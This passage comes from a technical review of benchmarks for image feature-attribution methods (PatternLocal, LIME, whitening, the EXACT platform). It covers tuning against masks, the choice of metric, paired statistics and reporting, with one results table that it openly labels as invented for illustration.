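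Varying α lets readers compare white and correlated noise at the same signal strength, which the original XAI-TRIS results allow only for XOR. But the range starts at α = 0.1, whereas the original benchmark used α = 0.02 for LIN with correlated noise. At α = 0.1, the shape is more than five times as strong relative to the background, so suppressors are less useful to a model.

The methods differed in how much there was to tune:

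| Method | Settings in the search |
|---|---|
| PatternLocal | Four: LIME's bandwidth, its own bandwidth, the shape of the distance weighting, the strength of regularization |
| LIME | One: bandwidth |
| Integrated Gradients | Two: number of steps, rule for adding up the gradients |
| GradientShap | Two: number of samples, amount of added noise |
| Saliency, DeepLift, Guided Backprop, Sobel, Laplace | None |

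### Results on XAI-TRIS

The main results are for the MLP, with a separate importance value for every pixel. In XOR and RIGID, PatternLocal did clearly better than the other methods overall, except in RIGID with correlated noise, where it beat the other attribution methods but matched or did worse than the Sobel and Laplace filters.

Gjølbye and colleagues found PatternLocal's advantage in the heat maps most marked with white noise, which contains no suppressors. This suggests that PatternLocal does more than remove suppressors, since otherwise its advantage should be greatest with correlated noise. A likely reason is that the pixels of a shape vary together across images. Each pixel's covariance with the surrogate output then includes a part that follows the shape and fills it in evenly, even when the surrogate's weights are noisy. More even coverage lowers EMD, so a lower EMD for PatternLocal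 is not in itself evidence of less false attribution.

A separate experiment tests the role of suppressors more directly. It uses the XOR scenario with α = 0.2 and mixes the two kinds of noise:

background = β · smoothed noise + (1 − β) · white noise

As β rose from 0 to 1, every method except PatternLocal got worse, and PatternLocal's lead over LIME grew. This is the study's best evidence that the covariance step works as intended, because the task and the signal strength stay the same as β changes. The two ends of the range are the safest to compare, because the shape may stand out more in the middle. Two independent noises of equal strength, mixed half and half, have only 71% of the standard deviation of either one, unless the generator rescales the mixture.

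PatternLocal's lead over LIME also depends on how the methods represent an image. In the example heat maps, LIME improved markedly when Gjølbye and colleagues described each image by a limited number of common patterns instead of single pixels, and worsened with superpixels. PatternLocal changed little, except in RIGID with correlated noise, where the common patterns made it worse. The main comparison uses single pixels, which is not the best representation for LIME.

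Evidence from outside XAI-TRIS is weaker. On the brain lesion images, PatternLocal's rank depended on a threshold. The published version of the study adds recordings of brain activity from people imagining movements. Gjølbye and colleagues report physiologically plausible maps for these recordings, but we cannot use EMD or IME to confirm the result because the recordings have no known mask.

### What tuning against the masks can support

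A doctor who wants to explain a model's output for a real scan has no mask, so they cannot search for the settings with the lowest EMD. The tuned scores therefore show what each method can achieve when the relevant features are already known. This is reasonable to measure, but a user with default settings may get much worse maps.

Separate validation images protect less than usual against overfitting here. In LIN and XOR, every image has the same mask, so tuning on the validation masks means tuning on the test masks. Four settings are too few to encode the outlines of a T and an L, but they can still suit shapes of that size and position. In RIGID, the shapes change position but not size.

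Luck has only a minor effect on the best combination's score. If a method's EMD has a standard deviation of 0.03 between images, roughly as in the lesion test, its average over 2,000 images has a standard error of about 0.0007. The best of 200 equally good combinations would then look only about 0.002 better than it is.

The unequal number of settings is a more serious concern. All methods got the same 200-trial search, but it can't improve a method that has nothing to tune. Counting settings also understates the difference, because more steps in Integrated Gradients only make the sum of gradients more accurate, while a new bandwidth in LIME or PatternLocal changes what the map measures.

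Tuning may also favor PatternLocal over LIME. In the two-sensor calculation, PatternLocal with a very small bandwidth returns the surrogate's weights unchanged. If the same happens on images, its search range includes maps much like LIME's, so a tuned PatternLocal is unlikely to score worse than LIME on EMD. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the bandwidth of the underlying surrogate separately for the two methods. A cleaner test would keep the surrogate that works best for LIME and add only the covariance step.

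#### Tuning on mean squared error

EMD was both the tuning score and one of the two main scores in the results. IME provides a partial check because it was not used for tuning. However, faint importance spread evenly across a map raises both scores, so settings that remove it to lower EMD will also lower IME.

Gjølbye and colleagues therefore repeated the tuning with mean squared error (MSE) instead of EMD, using an MLP and a CNN on 8×8 images. MSE is the squared difference between the map and the mask, averaged over all pixels. They plotted EMD, IME and MSE for every combination of model and tuning score, but did not comment on how the rankings changed.

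The choice of metric can change which map ranks higher. For example, one map of the example grid could have all its mass on a single pixel of the block, and another could be uniform. The single-pixel map scores better on both EMD (0.086 against 0.47) and IME. But if the map and the mask each sum to 1, the single-pixel map has a worse MSE (0.012 against 0.004), because squaring gives more weight to one large excess than to many small ones. A search that minimized MSE would therefore choose the uniform map.

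Scaling both maps to a peak of 1 reverses this result. The single-pixel map is then wrong at 3 of 64 pixels, giving an MSE of 0.05, and the uniform map is wrong at 60, giving an MSE of 0.94. EMD and IME do not change with a map's scale, so they are safer for tuning. Researchers who tune on MSE have to report how they scaled the maps.

### The whitening study

In their 2026 study of whitening, Clark and colleagues mostly left the attribution methods at their default settings and changed the data instead. Whitening is a linear transformation that removes correlations between features and gives each one a variance of 1.

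They used the 8×8 version of XAI-TRIS, with 10,000 images per dataset, and smoothed the correlated noise over 3 pixels. They trained logistic regression, an MLP and a CNN on the original correlated images and again after each of five transformations, requiring 80% accuracy each time. They then scored 16 attribution methods on precision and EMD. Images with white noise served as the reference for what maps look like without suppressors.

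Both scores were worse with correlated noise than with white noise. Three of the transformations (sphering, symmetric orthogonalization and optimal signal preservation) brought the averages almost back to the white-noise level. All three rely on the inverse square root of a similar matrix, so they hardly count as independent successes. Cholesky whitening and partial regression helped less. Cholesky whitening leaves the top-left pixel unchanged and adjusts the others in order, row by row, and Clark and colleagues tried only this order.

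The main results are averages over all attribution methods and all four scenarios. When Clark and colleagues looked at the methods individually, the improvement was not consistent. The average also combines scenarios of different difficulty. In the 8×8 images, random maps have a precision of 0.125 in LIN, where the mask has eight pixels, but 0.06 in RIGID, where it has four.

#### What whitening does to the mask

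Clark and colleagues also analysed a two-feature problem mathematically. Partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part of it that the other feature cannot predict, was the only transformation that removed the suppressor from the best linear classifier, but it was among the least effective on images. They explain that with more than two features, each residual depends on all the other features, so the two-feature result no longer holds.

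The two-sensor example shows another difficulty. In the table, signal and noise each have a variance of 1, and the map consists of the absolute weights of the best predictor.

| Data | Weights | IME, first feature relevant | Correlation of second feature with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sphering | 0.89, −0.45 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| Cholesky whitening | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.50 | −0.71 |
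| Partial regression | 1, 0 | 0 | −0.71 |

Sphering lowers IME from 0.50 to 0.33, but the second feature now contains part of the signal, so it is no longer a suppressor and giving it importance is not clearly a mistake. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that whitening can mix informative and uninformative components, and they still score the maps against the original tetrominoes. This is sensible if a user will lay the map over the original image. But researchers who transform the data should state whether their mask applies to the features before or after the transformation.

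Each transformation also required a new model, so the gain may come partly from the models learning the task differently. The scores cannot separate this from an effect on the attribution methods.

### What EXACT standardizes

The EXACT platform of Clark and colleagues standardizes many of the choices that differ between studies. Each dataset is a separate challenge. Participants download training and validation images, a trained model and a code template that takes a model and data and returns maps. They add their method to the template and upload the code. The platform runs it in an isolated container on test images that participants never see, and computes precision, EMD and IMA. The results go on a leaderboard next to those of earlier methods.

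With this arrangement, everyone explains the same model on the same images, and one scoring program prepares all the maps. Methods from two papers can then be compared without either team running the other's code.

Keeping the test masks secret doesn't rule out cheating on LIN, MULT and XOR, because their masks never change. A participant could work out the masks from the training images and get a perfect score on all three measures with code that always returns the T and the L. One safeguard would be to also run every submission on an untrained copy of the network, since a map that scores equally well there can't be explaining what the model learned.

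The published design also sets no limit on tuning. A participant who knows the masks can tune as thoroughly as Gjølbye and colleagues did, while the older methods on the leaderboard keep the settings from earlier studies. In addition, a ranking obtained with one fixed model may not hold for another. Clark and colleagues cite a study of the lesion images in which networks with deeper pre-training, or pre-training on similar images, led to better maps.

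### Planning a new comparison

The people running a comparison should settle the following points before they compute any score on test images:

1. **Mask and preparation.** Write down which pixels count as relevant and how the code turns raw importance values into a map. Include the rule for all-zero maps and, for precision, the rule for ties.
2. **Tuning score.** Tune on one score and report at least one other. EMD is a better choice for tuning than IME, which rewards a few bright pixels. Report the scores at default settings too, since these are closer to what a user without masks will get.
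3. **Tuning budget.** Give every method the same number of trials and, as far as possible, a similar range of meaningful settings. A method without settings can enter in a variant that has some. SmoothGrad, for example, makes it possible to tune a gradient map through the amount of noise and the number of copies.
4. **Transfer.** Apply the settings chosen in one scenario to another, such as from XOR to RIGID. If a method keeps its lead, the lead does not depend on knowing the test mask.

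#### Pairing methods on the same images

Some images are hard for every method, so it is best to subtract two methods' scores image by image and average the differences. Suppose each method's EMD has a standard deviation of 0.03 across 500 images, and the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.0008, compared with 0.0019 if the methods had used separate sets of images. A gap of 0.002 would be more than twice the first standard error and about equal to the second.

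With many images, even unimportant differences become statistically significant. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) gives an example, although it uses other scores. In one comparison over 1,475 samples, the average difference on the pointing game is 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.029 to 0.078. The p-value is about 0.00002, or 0.00016 after correction for the number of comparisons. But the difference is only 0.11 times the standard deviation between samples, so it is little help in predicting which method will do better on a single image.

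In another comparison from *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, the methods show no clear difference on the pointing game (p = 0.44) but differ by 0.027, or 0.60 standard deviations, on rank accuracy, which is the same measure as precision. Reporting only one of these scores would have misled readers about how far the methods differ.

#### Repeating over models and datasets

Scores from thousands of test images still describe only one trained model. Gjølbye and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that others can reproduce their numbers, but a different seed could produce a model that uses other pixels. They show the standard deviation across images and say that the standard error is too small to see. Neither measures how much the scores would change with another model.

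A study comparing methods should train several models for each scenario, average the paired differences within each model, and treat these averages as the data points. Five models are few, but they at least show whether the same method performs best each time. Newly generated datasets also help, especially if they use other shapes and positions. Clark and colleagues found that some methods respond strongly to pixel brightness, which is a reason to include a version with the brightness scale reversed.

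### Laying out the results

In this table, the numbers for methods A and B and the Laplace filter are invented. They represent averages over the test images of five models, with the range for the middle half of the images in brackets. The numbers for the uniform map are the approximate chance levels for 64×64 XAI-TRIS images.

| Scenario (correlated noise) | Map | EMD | IME | EMD / chance | IME / chance |
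|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | Method A | 0.070 (0.055–0.085) | 0.52 (0.45–0.60) | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| XOR | Method B | 0.085 (0.070–0.100) | 0.41 (0.34–0.48) | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| XOR | Laplace filter | 0.105 (0.098–0.112) | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| XOR | Uniform map | 0.125 | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| RIGID | Method A | 0.160 (0.110–0.205) | 0.66 (0.55–0.78) | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| RIGID | Method B | 0.120 (0.080–0.155) | 0.60 (0.48–0.72) | 0.40 | 0.63 |
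| RIGID | Laplace filter | 0.090 (0.070–0.110) | 0.45 (0.38–0.52) | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| RIGID | Uniform map | 0.300 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |

The Laplace filter has the worst EMD of the three methods in XOR, but a single average over both scenarios would rank it first, at 0.098, ahead of method B at 0.103 and method A at 0.115. It ranks first because EMD values are larger in RIGID, which gives that scenario more influence on the average. A full report would also plot the distribution of scores for each scenario, since two groups of images can have very different scores but the same average and the same range for the middle half of their scores.

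In XOR, method A is better on EMD and method B is better on IME. Comparing the methods on all five models shows whether this is an accident of one model. Suppose the EMD differences (A minus B) are −0.010, −0.013, −0.015, −0.017 and −0.020, with an average of −0.015 (95% interval −0.020 to −0.010). Suppose also that the IME differences are 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.14, with an average of 0.11 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.14). The two metrics then rank the methods in opposite orders in every model. This reversal needs an explanation, and averaging the two scores into one would hide it.

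The one-sided transport cost, computed by moving each bit of importance to its nearest relevant pixel, helps explain why method B has a higher EMD than method A. The ordinary transport cost is 6.2 pixels for A and 7.6 for B. Suppose the one-sided cost is 3.0 pixels for A and 2.1 for B. B's importance is then closer to the relevant pixels on average, and its higher EMD comes from the remaining 5.5 pixels (3.2 for A), which reflect uneven coverage of the T and the L. The report can then state that method B is better at avoiding irrelevant pixels and method A is better at showing both shapes.
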